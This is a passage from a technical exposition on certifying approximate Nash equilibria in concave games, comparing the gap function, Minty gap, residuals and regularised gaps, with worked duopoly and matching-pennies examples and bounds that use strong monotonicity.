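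The modified duopoly with c = 3, which has three equilibria and is not monotone, illustrates the bound. At (4.4, 0.1), close to the equilibrium (4.5, 0), F = (0.1, 4.4). Both components are positive, so both maximisations end at zero output. The firms' shares are 0.1 × 4.4 = 0.44 and 4.4 × 0.1 = 0.44, which gives G = 0.88. Firm 1 could actually gain 0.0025 and firm 2 could gain 0.43, for a total of 0.4325, which is less than G.

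Each share bounds that player's own gain from deviating, so the profile is an ε-equilibrium with ε equal to the largest share. At (4.4, 0.1) the largest share is 0.44, so the profile is a 0.44-equilibrium. The total alone would show only that it is a 0.88-equilibrium.

### Computing the gap, exactly or safely

Once F(x) is known, the expression to maximise is linear in y. *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (2023) writes the gap as a sum of separate maximisations, one per player, so a checker can solve n small problems instead of one large one. If a player's strategies form an interval, the maximum is at an endpoint. If they are mixed strategies, the maximum is at the single action with the highest expected payoff. If linear constraints define the strategy set, finding the maximum is a linear programme.

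At the profile (3.1, 2.9) in the original duopoly, F = (0.1, −0.1). Firm 1 would gain by producing slightly less, so its share of the gap is largest at y_1 = 0, where it is 0.1 × 3.1 = 0.31. Firm 2 would gain by producing slightly more, so its share is largest at y_2 = 9, where it is 0.1 × (9 − 2.9) = 0.61. The gap is therefore 0.92, which is far larger than the firms' true gains. Their best replies are 3.05 and 2.95, and each firm would gain 0.0025 by switching, for a total of 0.005.

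For the power company with many plants and constraints, the linear programme may be so large that the solver stops early. The value of F_i(x)·(x_i − y_i) at the solver's current y_i may then be below the maximum, so it can't be used as an upper bound on the company's possible gain. The checker can get an upper bound from linear programming duality instead.

Suppose player i's strategies are the vectors y_i ≥ 0 with Ay_i = b. Let λ be any vector for which every component of Aᵀλ is at most the matching component of F_i(x). Since y_i has no negative components,

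F_i(x)·y_i ≥ (Aᵀλ)·y_i = λ·(Ay_i) = λ·b.

Player i's share is therefore at most F_i(x)·x_i − λ·b. Any such λ is a feasible point of the dual programme and gives a valid bound, even if it is not optimal. Anyone can verify the bound by multiplying out Aᵀλ and comparing it with F_i(x), without solving an optimisation problem.

*Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium using Inverse Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis, 2013) states the result for a wider class of constraints, under a mild regularity condition. In that version, x is an ε-approximate solution if and only if some dual feasible point proves that it is, so the best λ gives the smallest ε for which x is an ε-approximate solution.

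In the duopoly, firm 2's output and unused capacity add up to 9. The dual vector is then a single number λ that must be at most F_2 = −0.1 and at most 0, and the bound is F_2q_2 − 9λ. Choosing λ = −0.1 gives −0.29 + 0.9 = 0.61, the exact share. Choosing λ = −0.12 gives 0.79, which is looser but still a valid bound. An unfinished search that had reached y_2 = 8 would give 0.51, which is too low.

Bertsimas and his co-authors use these conditions in reverse. They assume that observed profiles, such as the prices two competing firms set, are near equilibrium, and look for payoffs that make the gaps small. The payoffs enter the conditions only through F, so if F depends linearly on the unknown parameters, as it does with linear demand, finding the parameters is a linear or similarly tractable problem.

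The gradients may also be estimates. If the estimate of F(x) is off by a vector of length at most e, and no two points of X are more than D apart, the computed gap is off by at most eD. Adding eD to the computed gap therefore gives an upper bound on the true gap.

### Why the gap is exact in finite games

In a finite game with mixed strategies, each player's payoff is linear in their own strategy, so it equals its tangent approximation. The inequality in the proof then becomes an equality, and G(x) equals the total deviation gain. Each player's contribution to this total is the expected payoff of their best action minus the expected payoff of their current mixture.

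In matching pennies, the gap at (0.6, 0.5) is 0.2, which equals the total gain found earlier. At (0.6, 0.7), F = (−0.8, 0.4). Player 1's share of the gap is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, reached by switching to always heads, and player 2's is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, reached by switching to always tails. The payoffs confirm these gains, since player 1 earns 0.08 and could earn 0.4, while player 2 earns −0.08 and could earn 0.2.

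In a two-player zero-sum game the current payoffs cancel, so the total gain is the sum of what the two players could earn by each switching strategy alone, here 0.4 + 0.2. Nemirovski and colleagues identify this sum with the duality gap of optimisation theory. It is also the total amount by which the players' guaranteed payoffs fall short of the best possible. A fair coin guarantees either player an average of at least 0. Showing heads with probability 0.6 guarantees player 1 only −0.2, because player 2 may always show tails, and player 2's probability of 0.7 guarantees player 2 only −0.4. These shortfalls of 0.2 and 0.4 add up to the same 0.6. A small gap in a zero-sum game therefore shows that each player's strategy guarantees nearly as much as any strategy could.

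Exactness doesn't depend on monotonicity either. The common-interest game where both players receive x_1x_2 is not monotone, but each payoff is linear in the player's own strategy. At (1/2, 1/2), F = (−1/2, −1/2), and both maximisations give y_i = 1. Each player's share of G is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so G = 0.5. This equals the total gain, since each player would gain 1/4 by switching to 1.

### How loose the gap can be

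When a payoff is curved, the gap ignores the curvature and follows the tangent to the edge of the strategy set. At (3.1, 2.9), firm 2's payoff rises at a rate of 0.1. The tangent extends this rate from 2.9 to 9, although the real payoff stops rising at 2.95. The gap of 0.92 is 184 times the true total gain.

The gap overstates the total gain by a larger factor closer to the equilibrium. At (3.01, 2.99) the gap is 0.09 and the total gain is 0.00005, about 1,800 times smaller. Near an interior equilibrium, the gain shrinks with the square of the slope, while the gap shrinks only with the slope. Using the gap to prove that the total gain is at most 0.005 therefore requires firms on this line to be within about 0.00056 of the equilibrium output, although the gain is already that small within 0.1.

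A converse bound limits the looseness. Suppose player i's payoff gradient is L_i-Lipschitz in the player's own strategy, meaning that when x_i moves by some distance, the gradient changes by at most L_i times that distance. Let D_i be the diameter of X_i, the largest distance between two of its points. If player i can gain at most δ_i by deviating, then player i's share of the gap is at most the larger of

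√(2L_iD_i²δ_i) and 2δ_i.

To derive this, write g for player i's share and let y_i be the strategy that attains it. The payoff starts out from x_i towards y_i with slope g per unit of t, where t runs from 0 at x_i to 1 at y_i. The Lipschitz condition limits how fast this slope can fall, so at the point t the player has gained at least

tg − L_iD_i²t²/2.

No deviation gains more than δ_i, so this expression is at most δ_i for every t between 0 and 1. If g ≤ L_iD_i², setting t = g/(L_iD_i²) makes the expression g²/(2L_iD_i²), and solving for g gives the square-root bound. If g > L_iD_i², setting t = 1 makes it g − L_iD_i²/2, which exceeds g/2, so g < 2δ_i.

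In the duopoly, L_i = 2 and D_i = 9, so a gain of 0.0025 allows a share of up to √0.81 = 0.9. The actual shares at (3.1, 2.9) are 0.31 and 0.61. The bound matches these exactly if the diameter is replaced with the distance from each firm's strategy to the point that attains the maximum, which is 3.1 for firm 1 and 6.1 for firm 2. A quadratic payoff therefore attains this tighter bound, so the square root is not an artefact of the derivation.

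The gap can be a much tighter bound on a player's gain when the player is near a boundary and their payoff rises towards it. At (4.4, 0.1) in the modified duopoly, each firm's share of the gap is 0.44. Firm 1, whose best reply is interior, can gain only 0.0025. Firm 2, which would do best to shut down, can gain 0.43, which is close to its share because the tangent extends only over the short distance from 0.1 to 0. Under the conditions of the converse bound, a small gap and small gains still imply each other, but a sharp bound for interior equilibria has to account for curvature. For strongly monotone games, the regularised gap does this by subtracting a quadratic term.

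### Other measures of error

The most direct alternative is to compute the total deviation gain itself by maximising over y the Nikaido–Isoda function, the sum over i of u_i(y_i; x) − u_i(x). Jelassi, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues (2020), in *Extragradient with player sampling for faster Nash equilibrium finding*, call this maximum the functional Nash error and use it to measure how fast their algorithm converges. Computing it gives an exact answer but requires a full concave maximisation for each player and access to payoffs as well as gradients.

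Stopping a maximisation early again underestimates the player's best possible payoff, and the tangent again gives an upper bound. For any trial strategy y_i, concavity implies that player i's best possible payoff is at most u_i(y_i; x) plus the maximum over z_i of ∇_i u_i(y_i; x)·(z_i − y_i). At (3.1, 2.9), if firm 1 tries an output of 3.06, it earns 0.0024 more than at 3.1. The slope at 3.06 is −0.02, so the tangent adds at most 0.02 × 3.06 = 0.0612. The firm's gain is therefore at most 0.0636, about a fifth of the 0.31 bound from the tangent at 3.1. A checker can therefore get a tighter bound by taking a few steps towards each player's best reply.

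The projection residual comes from the fixed-point map in the existence proof. With step size 1, it is the distance r = |x − P(x − F(x))| that the map moves x, and it is zero exactly at the solutions. It costs one projection, but it is a distance and not an amount of payoff, so it needs converting. Let p = P(x − F(x)) and let D be the diameter of X. The projection property gives F(x)·(p − y) ≤ (x − p)·(p − y) ≤ rD for every y, and F(x)·(x − p) is at most |F(x)|r. Adding the two,

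G(x) ≤ r(D + |F(x)|).

Cai and Zheng prefer the tangent residual, the smallest length of F(x) + c over all vectors c in the normal cone at x. The normal cone contains the vectors that make a right or obtuse angle with every feasible move from x. For any such c and every feasible y, F(x)·(x − y) ≤ (F(x) + c)·(x − y), so the gap is at most D times the tangent residual.

At an interior point no constraint binds, so the tangent residual is just |F(x)|, which can be large even right next to an equilibrium on the boundary. At (4.4, 0.1) in the modified duopoly, the tangent residual is 4.4, which only bounds the gap by 56. The projection there moves each firm by 0.1, which gives r = 0.14 and a bound of 2.42, much closer to the actual gap of 0.88. The tangent residual can therefore be large when the gap is small, although a small tangent residual does guarantee a small gap.

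The tangent residual is useful mainly in convergence proofs. *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (2022) reports that in numerical experiments the projection residual did not always decrease from one step of the extragradient method, a standard algorithm for monotone problems, to the next. The paper therefore proves a convergence rate for the tangent residual and uses that rate to derive one for the projection residual.

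### The Minty gap

The Minty form of the inequality has its own measure of error, the Minty gap:

the maximum over y in X of F(y)·(x − y).

The Minty gap is a maximum over y of functions that are linear in x, so it is convex in x for any F. Pappalardo and his co-authors note that G, by contrast, is generally neither convex nor differentiable. Convexity suits algorithms that average the profiles they visit. But the Minty gap can be hard to evaluate even at one profile, because y also appears inside F, so the maximisation is generally not concave.

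If F is monotone, then F(y)·(x − y) ≤ F(x)·(x − y) for every y, so the Minty gap is at most G(x). Sakos remarks that it may therefore be the tighter measure. It is tighter as a measure of error in the inequality, but it doesn't necessarily bound the gains from deviating. At (4, 4) in the duopoly, the maximum is at y = (3.5, 3.5), where F = (1.5, 1.5), so the Minty gap is 1.5 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. Each firm could gain 2.25 by deviating, so (4, 4) is not a 1.5-equilibrium. The total gain, 4.5, lies between the Minty gap and G, which is 24.

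The tangent at the new strategy explains how the Minty expression can fall short. Concavity gives

F_i(y_i; x)·(x_i − y_i) ≤ u_i(y_i; x) − u_i(x) ≤ F_i(x)·(x_i − y_i),

where F_i(y_i; x) is player i's component of F after the switch to y_i. Cavazzuti and colleagues use this pair of inequalities to place the largest gain of any one player between a Minty-type and a Stampacchia-type measure, both restricted to deviations by one player. With joint test profiles, Nemirovski, Onn and Rothblum show that the Minty gap is at most the total gain in one-player problems and in two-player zero-sum games. The order is not general. In the modified duopoly with c = 1.5, raising one firm's output slightly from the equilibrium and lowering the other's by the same amount produces a Minty gap of twice the total gain.

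A small Minty gap still proves something about gains, with a logarithmic loss. Take a convex Nash problem with m players, and suppose that |F| is at most L everywhere and X has diameter D. Writing ν for the Minty gap at x, Nemirovski and his co-authors prove that the total deviation gain is at most

m[ν ln(LD/ν) + ν].

In their proof, player i moves in a straight line from an alternative y_i back to x_i while the other players' strategies stay fixed. Let z(t) be the profile after a fraction t of the way. Player i's payoff falls along the path at the rate F_i(z(t))·(x_i − y_i). This rate is at most LD, because |F| is at most L and the path's length is at most D. The definition of the Minty gap also gives F(z(t))·(x − z(t)) ≤ ν. Since only player i's strategy differs between x and z(t), and it differs by (1 − t)(x_i − y_i), the rate is at most ν/(1 − t). Integrating the smaller of the two bounds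 from t = 0 to t = 1 gives ν ln(LD/ν) + ν, which bounds what player i could gain by switching from x_i to y_i.

The same paper gives a one-player example that attains the bound. A player chooses a number x between 0 and D, and the cost rises at a rate equal to the smaller of L and ν/(D − x). At x = D the Minty gap is exactly ν, because a test point y contributes at most ν/(D − y) times D − y. But moving to 0 would save the player ν ln(LD/ν) + ν. With L = D = 1 and ν = 0.01, the saving is 0.056, more than five times the Minty gap. With ν = 0.001 it is 0.0079, about eight times the gap. This factor grows without limit as ν shrinks, though slowly. The gap G at the same point is 1, because it multiplies the slope at x = D by the length of the whole interval.

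In the duopoly, the diameter of X is 9√2, about 12.7, and |F| is at most 18√2, about 25.5.

| Measure | Value at (4, 4) | Bound it proves on the total gain | What it takes to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total deviation gain | 4.5 | 4.5 | a concave maximisation for each player |
| Gap G | 24 | 24 | a linear maximisation for each player |
| Projection residual | 4.24 | 72 | one projection onto X |
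| Tangent residual | 4.24 | 54 | one projection onto the normal cone |
| Minty gap | 1.5 | 19.1 | one maximisation over all profiles, often not concave |

The Minty gap gives a better bound than G here, but only because F is simple enough to make the maximisation over y easy. Algorithms for monotone problems usually avoid that maximisation by recording weights on the profiles they have visited and using them to certify a bound. None of the measures alone gives the distance from x to an equilibrium, so strong monotonicity is usually assumed as well when that distance is needed.

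### When payoffs are not concave

Without concavity, the payoff can rise above its tangent, so a small gap no longer bounds the gain from every deviation. It still limits the gain from small deviations. If player i's gradient is L_i-Lipschitz, a deviation of length s gains at most player i's share of the gap plus L_is²/2. For a single player with payoff x² on [−1, 1], the gap at x = 0 is zero and L = 2, so a move of length s gains at most s². The actual gain equals this bound, so a move to either end gains 1 even though the gap is zero.

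Improving on this quadratic term is hard in general. *On Tractable $\Phi$-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (2024) studies profiles, including correlated ones, from which no deviation of size at most δ gains more than ε. Efficient algorithms exist for some classes of deviations when ε is of order δ², but the paper proves that computing such a profile is NP-hard when ε must shrink faster than δ².

When payoffs are only pseudoconcave, equilibria and solutions still coincide, so a gap of zero proves that a profile is an equilibrium, but a small positive gap does not bound how much a player could gain by deviating. Suppose a single player chooses x in [−5, 5] and receives exp(−x²), a bell curve. At x = 5 the slope is about −1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the gap is ten times its magnitude, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹, but moving to x = 0 would raise the payoff from almost 0 to 1.

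Gradient domination is a quantitative substitute for concavity. It requires that a player's possible gain be at most a constant times a first-order measure of error. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) uses this condition for games in which players act repeatedly as the state changes and payoffs are not concave in the players' policies. The proof bounds each player's gain by a first-order quantity, then bounds that quantity by the length of a projected gradient step divided by the step size. The resulting constant grows as players give more weight to the future. For general minimax problems, where the objective need not be convex for the minimizing player or concave for the maximizing player, current work often aims only to satisfy first-order conditions. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (2026) shows how to satisfy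 these conditions to within error ε, under local assumptions on the objective, using a number of gradient evaluations that grows roughly as 1/ε².

The converse bound still holds in a non-concave game with Lipschitz gradients, because its derivation doesn't use concavity. If player i's share of the gap is g, player i can gain at least the smaller of g²/(2L_iD_i²) and g/2. A large gap therefore still proves that a profile is far from being an approximate equilibrium, although a small gap doesn't prove that it is close.

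The Minty bound also holds without concavity, provided the payoffs are differentiable with continuous gradients. The argument along the path from y_i to x_i uses only the size of F and the Minty gap, so any profile with a small enough Minty gap is an approximate equilibrium. Cavazzuti, Pappalardo and Passacantando prove, without assuming convexity, that a profile is a Nash equilibrium if it satisfies the Minty inequality exactly against every deviation by a single player. But a game that is not concave may have no profile with a small Minty gap. For the payoff x² on [−1, 1], the Minty gap at x is 2 + 2|x|, which is never below 2 and equals 4 at the two best choices, x = −1 and x = 1.

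## What does strong monotonicity add?

Strong monotonicity makes it possible to bound the distance between a profile and an equilibrium. F is strongly monotone if, for some positive number μ, called the modulus,

(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≥ μ|x − y|² for all x and y in X.

Strict monotonicity is weaker than strong monotonicity. For example, the one-player game with payoff −x⁴ has F(x) = 4x³, which is strictly monotone but not strongly monotone. The product (F(x) − F(0))(x − 0) is 4x⁴, which for any positive μ is smaller than μx² when x is nonzero and close enough to 0.

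### Finding the modulus

The Jacobian test for monotonicity extends to strong monotonicity. F has modulus μ if and only if d·J(z)d ≥ μ|d|² for every profile z and direction d, which means that every eigenvalue of the symmetric part of J is at least μ throughout X. If J is continuous and X is compact, the smallest of these eigenvalues attains a minimum on X, so the game has a positive modulus whenever they are all positive. In such games, the condition that Leon, Sakos and colleagues call strict monotonicity therefore implies strong monotonicity.

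The duopoly's eigenvalues are 3 and 1 at every profile, so μ = 1. If two output pairs differ by (a, b), the product is

2a² + 2ab + 2b² = a² + b² + (a + b)²,

which is at least a² + b². The two are equal when one firm expands by exactly as much as the other contracts. In the modified duopoly, where each unit of the rival's output lowers the margin by c, the modulus is 2 − c for c between 0 and 2. It is 0.5 at c = 1.5, and at c = 2 no positive modulus remains.

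Matching pennies has no modulus, because its product is zero for every pair of profiles. Sakos points out that no two-player zero-sum game in mixed strategies is strongly monotone. The same is true of every finite game in which some player i has a choice of actions. If only i changes strategy, F_i stays the same because i's payoff is linear in i's own probabilities, so the product is zero although the two profiles differ.

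μ depends on the payoff units. Doubling all payoffs doubles μ but does not change the equilibria, so the bounds below always divide a quantity measured in payoffs by μ.

### Uniqueness

A strongly monotone game has exactly one equilibrium, x*. This is Rosen's theorem with equal weights. If x and y are both equilibria, the product ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ is at most zero, but strong monotonicity makes it at least μ|x − y|², so x = y.

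Strong monotonicity also guarantees that a solution exists when X is closed and convex but unbounded, as Pappalardo and colleagues note. Fix any profile y. For every other profile x,

F(x)·(x − y) ≥ F(y)·(x − y) + μ|x − y|².

When x is far from y, the squared term dominates, so the right side is positive and x cannot be a solution. We therefore only need to look in a large bounded part of X, where the existence theorem for compact sets applies. The duopoly would have the same equilibrium without the cap of 9 on output.

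### Small gains far from equilibrium

How much players could gain by deviating is a separate question from how far they are from equilibrium. A firm deciding whether to change its output cares about the gain, while an economist predicting output cares about the distance.

Without strong monotonicity, a δ-equilibrium can be far from the exact equilibrium even when δ is small. Suppose a single player chooses x in [0, 1] and receives u(x) = −δx, for a small δ > 0. The only equilibrium is x = 0. At x = 1 the player could gain only δ by switching to 0, so x = 1 is a δ-equilibrium, yet it is at distance 1 from the equilibrium. Here F is the constant δ, which is monotone but not strongly monotone.

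Conversely, a player cannot gain much by deviating close to an equilibrium if payoffs change at a limited rate. Suppose that each player's payoffs at any two profiles differ by at most K times the distance between the profiles, and let x be at distance r from an equilibrium. For any given deviation, the player's payoffs at x before and after deviating are each within Kr of the corresponding payoffs at the equilibrium. The player gains nothing by deviating at the equilibrium, and so gains at most 2Kr at x.

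In any given concave game, for each distance r there is some ε > 0 such that every ε-equilibrium lies within r of an equilibrium. This holds because if the gains along a sequence of profiles shrink to zero, every limit point of the sequence is an equilibrium. But this argument gives no estimate of how small ε must be. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) shows that in some finite games with three players and a single equilibrium, a profile can be an ε-equilibrium for a doubly exponentially small ε, of the form 1/2^(2^m), and still differ from the equilibrium by almost 1 in the probability of some action.

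Their construction relies on multiplication. With three players, one player's expected payoff can depend on the product of two other players' probabilities, so a game can be built whose equilibrium probabilities are the results of a chain of multiplications. Squaring 1/2 repeatedly gives 1/2^(2^m) in only m steps. A player in the game then chooses a certain action almost always or almost never, depending on which of two numbers is larger, and these numbers may differ by as little as 1/2^(2^m). If the player acts as though the wrong number were larger, the probability of that action changes by almost 1, but the player loses almost no expected payoff. For two-player games, by contrast, Etessami and Yannakakis prove that an ε with a manageable number of digits is always enough.

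They also show that finding a profile near an equilibrium is hard for three or more players, even when the equilibrium is unique. Estimating just one of the equilibrium's probabilities to within any constant below 1/2 is at least as hard as the square-root sum problem, which asks whether √d_1 + ... + √d_n ≤ k for given whole numbers. Researchers had tried since the 1970s, without success, to show that this problem is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked proofs.

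In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and on how many others choose each strategy. Even with three strategies per player, finding a point close to an exact equilibrium is as hard in these games as in general finite games (Liu, 2026, *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*). *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) lists the complexity of the same task as an open question for zero-sum games between a team and an adversary.

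### From the gap to a distance

In a strongly monotone game, the gap bounds the distance:

|x − x*| ≤ √(G(x)/μ).

For the proof, use x* as the test profile in the definition of the gap. This gives

G(x) ≥ F(x)·(x − x*) ≥ F(x*)·(x − x*) + μ|x − x*|² ≥ μ|x − x*|².

The second step uses strong monotonicity, and the third holds because x* solves the variational inequality. We can compute the bound from G(x) and μ without knowing x*.

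The bound is useful for the inverse problem that Bertsimas and colleagues study, in which an analyst estimates payoffs from observed behaviour. If the fitted operator is strongly monotone and an observed profile has a small gap, the equilibrium of the fitted game must lie near the observation. The analyst can therefore use the fitted game to predict behaviour as well as to explain it.

Even in a strongly monotone game, a player far from equilibrium can have little to gain by deviating. Suppose the payoff in the earlier example is −δx²/2 instead of −δx, so that F = δx and μ = δ. At x = 1 the player can gain only δ/2, although the best choice is still at distance 1. The gap there is δ, so the bound on the distance is √(δ/δ) = 1, which equals the true distance. A checker who knows μ can therefore work out how small the gap must be to guarantee that the profile is close to equilibrium.

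At (3.1, 2.9) in the duopoly, the gap is 0.92, so the bound on the distance to (3, 3) is 0.96. The true distance is 0.141. Most of the excess arises because the gap itself is loose.

The Minty gap also bounds the distance. Take the test profile halfway between x and x*, at y = (x + x*)/2. By strong monotonicity, F(y)·(y − x*) ≥ μ|y − x*|², and y − x* is the same vector as x − y. The Minty gap is therefore at least μ|x − x*|²/4, so

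|x − x*| ≤ 2√(Minty gap/μ).

At (3.1, 2.9) the Minty gap is 0.005, attained at (3.05, 2.95), and this bound gives the exact distance of 0.141. However, few games have a Minty gap this easy to compute.

### The regularised gap

Strong monotonicity also limits how much a player can gain by following a slope. If x and y differ only in player i's strategy, the condition reduces to

(F_i(x) − F_i(y))·(x_i − y_i) ≥ μ|x_i − y_i|².

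As player i moves in a straight line from x_i to y_i, the payoff's slope along the path must fall. After a fraction t of the way, it has fallen by at least μt|x_i − y_i|², if we measure the slope per unit of t. Integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

u_i(y_i; x) − u_i(x) ≤ F_i(x)·(x_i − y_i) − (μ/2)|x_i − y_i|².

In a strongly monotone game, each player's payoff is strongly concave in that player's own strategy. It lies below its tangent by at least a positive constant times the squared distance from the point of tangency, whereas a payoff that is only concave can coincide with its tangent everywhere.

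The regularised gap, which the optimisation researcher Masao Fukushima introduced, includes this correction. For a chosen positive α, it is

G_α(x) = the maximum over y in X of F(x)·(x − y) − (α/2)|x − y|².

Setting α = μ, maximising the inequality above over y_i and summing over the players shows that the total deviation gain is at most G_μ(x). The same quantity bounds the distance. With y = x*, the first term in the maximum is at least μ|x − x*|², as in the previous proof, and the correction takes away half of that. So G_μ(x) ≥ (μ/2)|x − x*|², or

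|x − x*| ≤ √(2G_μ(x)/μ).

At (3.1, 2.9), F = (0.1, −0.1) and μ = 1. Each firm contributes the maximum of 0.1s − s²/2, where s is the size of its move in the profitable direction. The maximum is 0.005, at s = 0.1, so G_μ = 0.01. The total gain is therefore at most 0.01, and its true value is 0.005. The distance to the equilibrium is at most √0.02 ≈ 0.141, which equals the true distance. The ordinary gap gave bounds of 0.92 on the total gain and 0.96 on the distance.

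Computing G_α takes one projection, because completing the square shows that the maximising y is the point of X nearest to x − F(x)/α. This point is always unique, and G_α is differentiable whenever F is continuously differentiable. Pappalardo and colleagues describe several methods that use this to search for an equilibrium by minimising G_α directly.

The bound on gains needs only the curvature of each payoff in the player's own strategy, which may be greater than μ. In the duopoly, each firm's slope falls by 2 for every unit it adds to its own output, so α = 2. At (3.1, 2.9), the bound is then 0.005, which is the exact total gain. The bound is also exact in the modified duopoly with c = 3, even though that game is not monotone. At (4.4, 0.1), it gives 0.0025 for firm 1 and 0.44 − 0.01 = 0.43 for firm 2, which are their true gains.

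Overstating the curvature makes the bounds invalid. For example, assuming μ = 4 for the duopoly gives a regularised gap of 0.0025 at (3.1, 2.9), half the true gain, and wrongly places the equilibrium within 0.035 of that point. A trustworthy certificate therefore needs a proven lower bound on μ.

A checker who knows the total deviation gain, but not F, can still bound the distance if the payoffs are smooth. Suppose that each player's gradient is L-Lipschitz in that player's own strategy, and write E for the total gain at x. Let each player in turn consider moving alone a fraction t of the way towards their part of x*. Together these deviations gain at least

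tF(x)·(x − x*) − (L/2)t²|x − x*|² ≥ (tμ − Lt²/2)|x − x*|².

The right side is largest at t = μ/L, where it equals μ²|x − x*|²/(2L). No set of individual deviations can gain more than E in total, so

|x − x*| ≤ √(2LE)/μ.

In the duopoly L = 2, and E = 0.005 at (3.1, 2.9) again gives a distance bound of 0.141. A total gain of at most μ²r²/(2L) guarantees that the players are within r of the equilibrium. Unless μ is tiny compared with L, the gain therefore doesn't have to be doubly exponentially small, as it does in Etessami and Yannakakis's games.

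### Why distance is hard to certify without a modulus

An algorithm can converge to an equilibrium without ever producing enough information to show how close it is. Nemirovski and colleagues prove this for a single player who minimises a smooth convex cost over a disc of radius 1. The algorithm picks points one at a time and receives the cost and all its derivatives at each. No such algorithm can both stop after finitely many points on every problem and always return a point less than 1/4 from a minimiser.

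The proof uses an adversary who adjusts the cost function as the algorithm searches. The adversary starts with a cost whose minimisers form a segment of length 1/2. If the algorithm picks a point on the segment, the adversary changes the cost slightly so that the new segment of minimisers avoids that point. This does not alter the cost near any earlier point, so everything the algorithm has received remains correct.

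If the algorithm stops and returns a point, at least one end of the segment is at distance 1/4 or more from that point. The adversary can change the cost once more, again without affecting any earlier answer, so that this end becomes the only minimiser and the returned point is wrong. If the algorithm never stops, the adversary makes the successive changes so small that the costs converge to a function in the same family, and the algorithm runs forever on that function.

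Simple gradient descent converges to a minimiser for every cost in this family, but no stopping rule can reliably detect when it has come within distance 1/4 of one. Certifying the cost is much easier. For the same family, an algorithm can guarantee a cost within ε of the minimum after a number of queries that grows only as ln(1/ε). The paper therefore measures accuracy by cost, though it concedes that distance is often what people want to know.

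If μ is known, the adversary cannot choose a cost that is flat, or even nearly flat, along a segment, because a cost with modulus μ exceeds its minimum by at least (μ/2)r² at distance r from the minimiser. If the algorithm has certified that its cost is within ε of the minimum, its distance from the minimiser is therefore at most √(2ε/μ). Nemirovski and colleagues know of no case in convex minimisation where one can certify distance without first bounding the cost and then converting that bound in a similar way.

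A checker who knows the payoffs can convert the gap into a bound on the distance to equilibrium without relying on strong monotonicity. In matching pennies the gap is |2p_1 − 1| + |2p_2 − 1|, and the distance to (1/2, 1/2) is at most half the gap. At (0.6, 0.7) the gap is 0.6, so the bound is 0.3, and the true distance is 0.22. This bound shrinks in proportion to the gap rather than to its square root. The factor of one half depends on the game's payoffs, and if both players' payoffs were a thousand times smaller, the distance could be 500 times the gap.

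### How far the equilibrium moves when payoffs change

Payoffs in applications are usually estimates, so it matters how much an error in them shifts the equilibrium. Suppose that F has modulus μ and solution x*, and that another operator F′ on the same set X has a solution x′. If F and F′ differ at x′ by a vector of length at most e, then

|x′ − x*| ≤ e/μ.

To prove this, start from strong monotonicity:

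μ|x′ − x*|² ≤ (F(x′) − F(x*))·(x′ − x*) ≤ F(x′)·(x′ − x*).

The second step holds because x* solves the original inequality. Since x′ solves the new one, F′(x′)·(x′ − x*) ≤ 0, so subtracting this term from the right side does not decrease it. The right side is therefore at most (F(x′) − F′(x′))·(x′ − x*), which is at most e|x′ − x*|. Dividing by μ|x′ − x*| gives the result, which does not require the second game to be monotone.

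Suppose firm 1's unit cost in the duopoly rises by 0.3. This adds 0.3 to the first component of F, so the equilibrium can move by at most 0.3. It moves from (3, 3) to (2.8, 3.1), a distance of 0.22. If firm 1's cost rises by 0.3 while firm 2's falls by 0.3, then e = 0.42 and the equilibrium moves by the full 0.42, to (2.7, 3.3). If both costs rise by 0.3, e is again 0.42, but the equilibrium moves only a third as far, to (2.9, 2.9), because the game's curvature in that direction is 3 instead of 1.

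This bound applies to errors in the slopes of the payoffs. If only the payoffs' values are known to within ε, the slopes could be far off, and the guarantee is weaker. An equilibrium of the estimated game is then a 2ε-equilibrium of the true game, since the error can affect both a player's current payoff and the payoff from deviating. The gains from deviating, summed over n players, are at most 2nε, so the distance between the two games' equilibria is at most 2√(nLε)/μ. Reducing the error in the values by a factor of 100 therefore reduces this bound only by a factor of 10.

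The effect of changing the strategy sets is harder to bound. *A distributed algorithm for average aggregative games with coupling constraints* (Parise, Gentile and Lygeros, 2017) reviews the known results. When the strategy sets stay fixed, the solution moves at most in proportion to the change in F, as above. When the constraints change too, the known proportional bounds also require the gradients of the constraints that bind at the solution to be linearly independent. Under weaker assumptions, the available theorems show only that the solution changes continuously.

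Parise and her co-authors need such results because each player's cost in their model depends on the whole population's average strategy, but players communicate only with their neighbours in a network. Repeated exchanges give each player an estimate of the average, so the players in effect play a slightly different game. In a Cournot example with five markets and ten exchanges per update, no firm could improve its result in the true game by more than 0.14 per cent, as long as market capacity was not a constraint.

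### Making a monotone game strongly monotone

A game that is only monotone becomes strongly monotone after a small change to its payoffs. Subtracting (τ/2)|x_i|² from each player's payoff, for some positive τ, adds τx to F and therefore adds τ|x − y|² to the product (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y). The new game has a modulus of at least τ and a single equilibrium. Optimisers call this Tikhonov regularisation. The bounds in this section then apply to the new game, as do the faster algorithms that strong monotonicity allows.

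The equilibrium x′ of the new game is an approximate equilibrium of the original. In the new game, no player gains by switching to any y_i, so

u_i(y_i; x′) − (τ/2)|y_i|² ≤ u_i(x′) − (τ/2)|x′_i|².

Rearranging shows that player i's gain in the original game from switching to y_i is at most (τ/2)(|y_i|² − |x′_i|²), which is at most (τ/2) times the largest value of |y_i|² in X_i. Choosing τ so that this last bound equals ε for the player with the largest strategies is enough to give an ε-equilibrium. If an algorithm finds only an approximate equilibrium of the new game, its error adds to the bound.

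In matching pennies with τ = 0.1, the penalty on p_i is 0.05p_i², so no player's gain can exceed 0.05. Setting the new operator to zero gives

4p_2 = 2 + 0.1p_1 and 4p_1 = 2 − 0.1p_2,

whose solution is approximately (0.487, 0.512). Each player could gain about 0.025 in the original game, half of what the bound allows.

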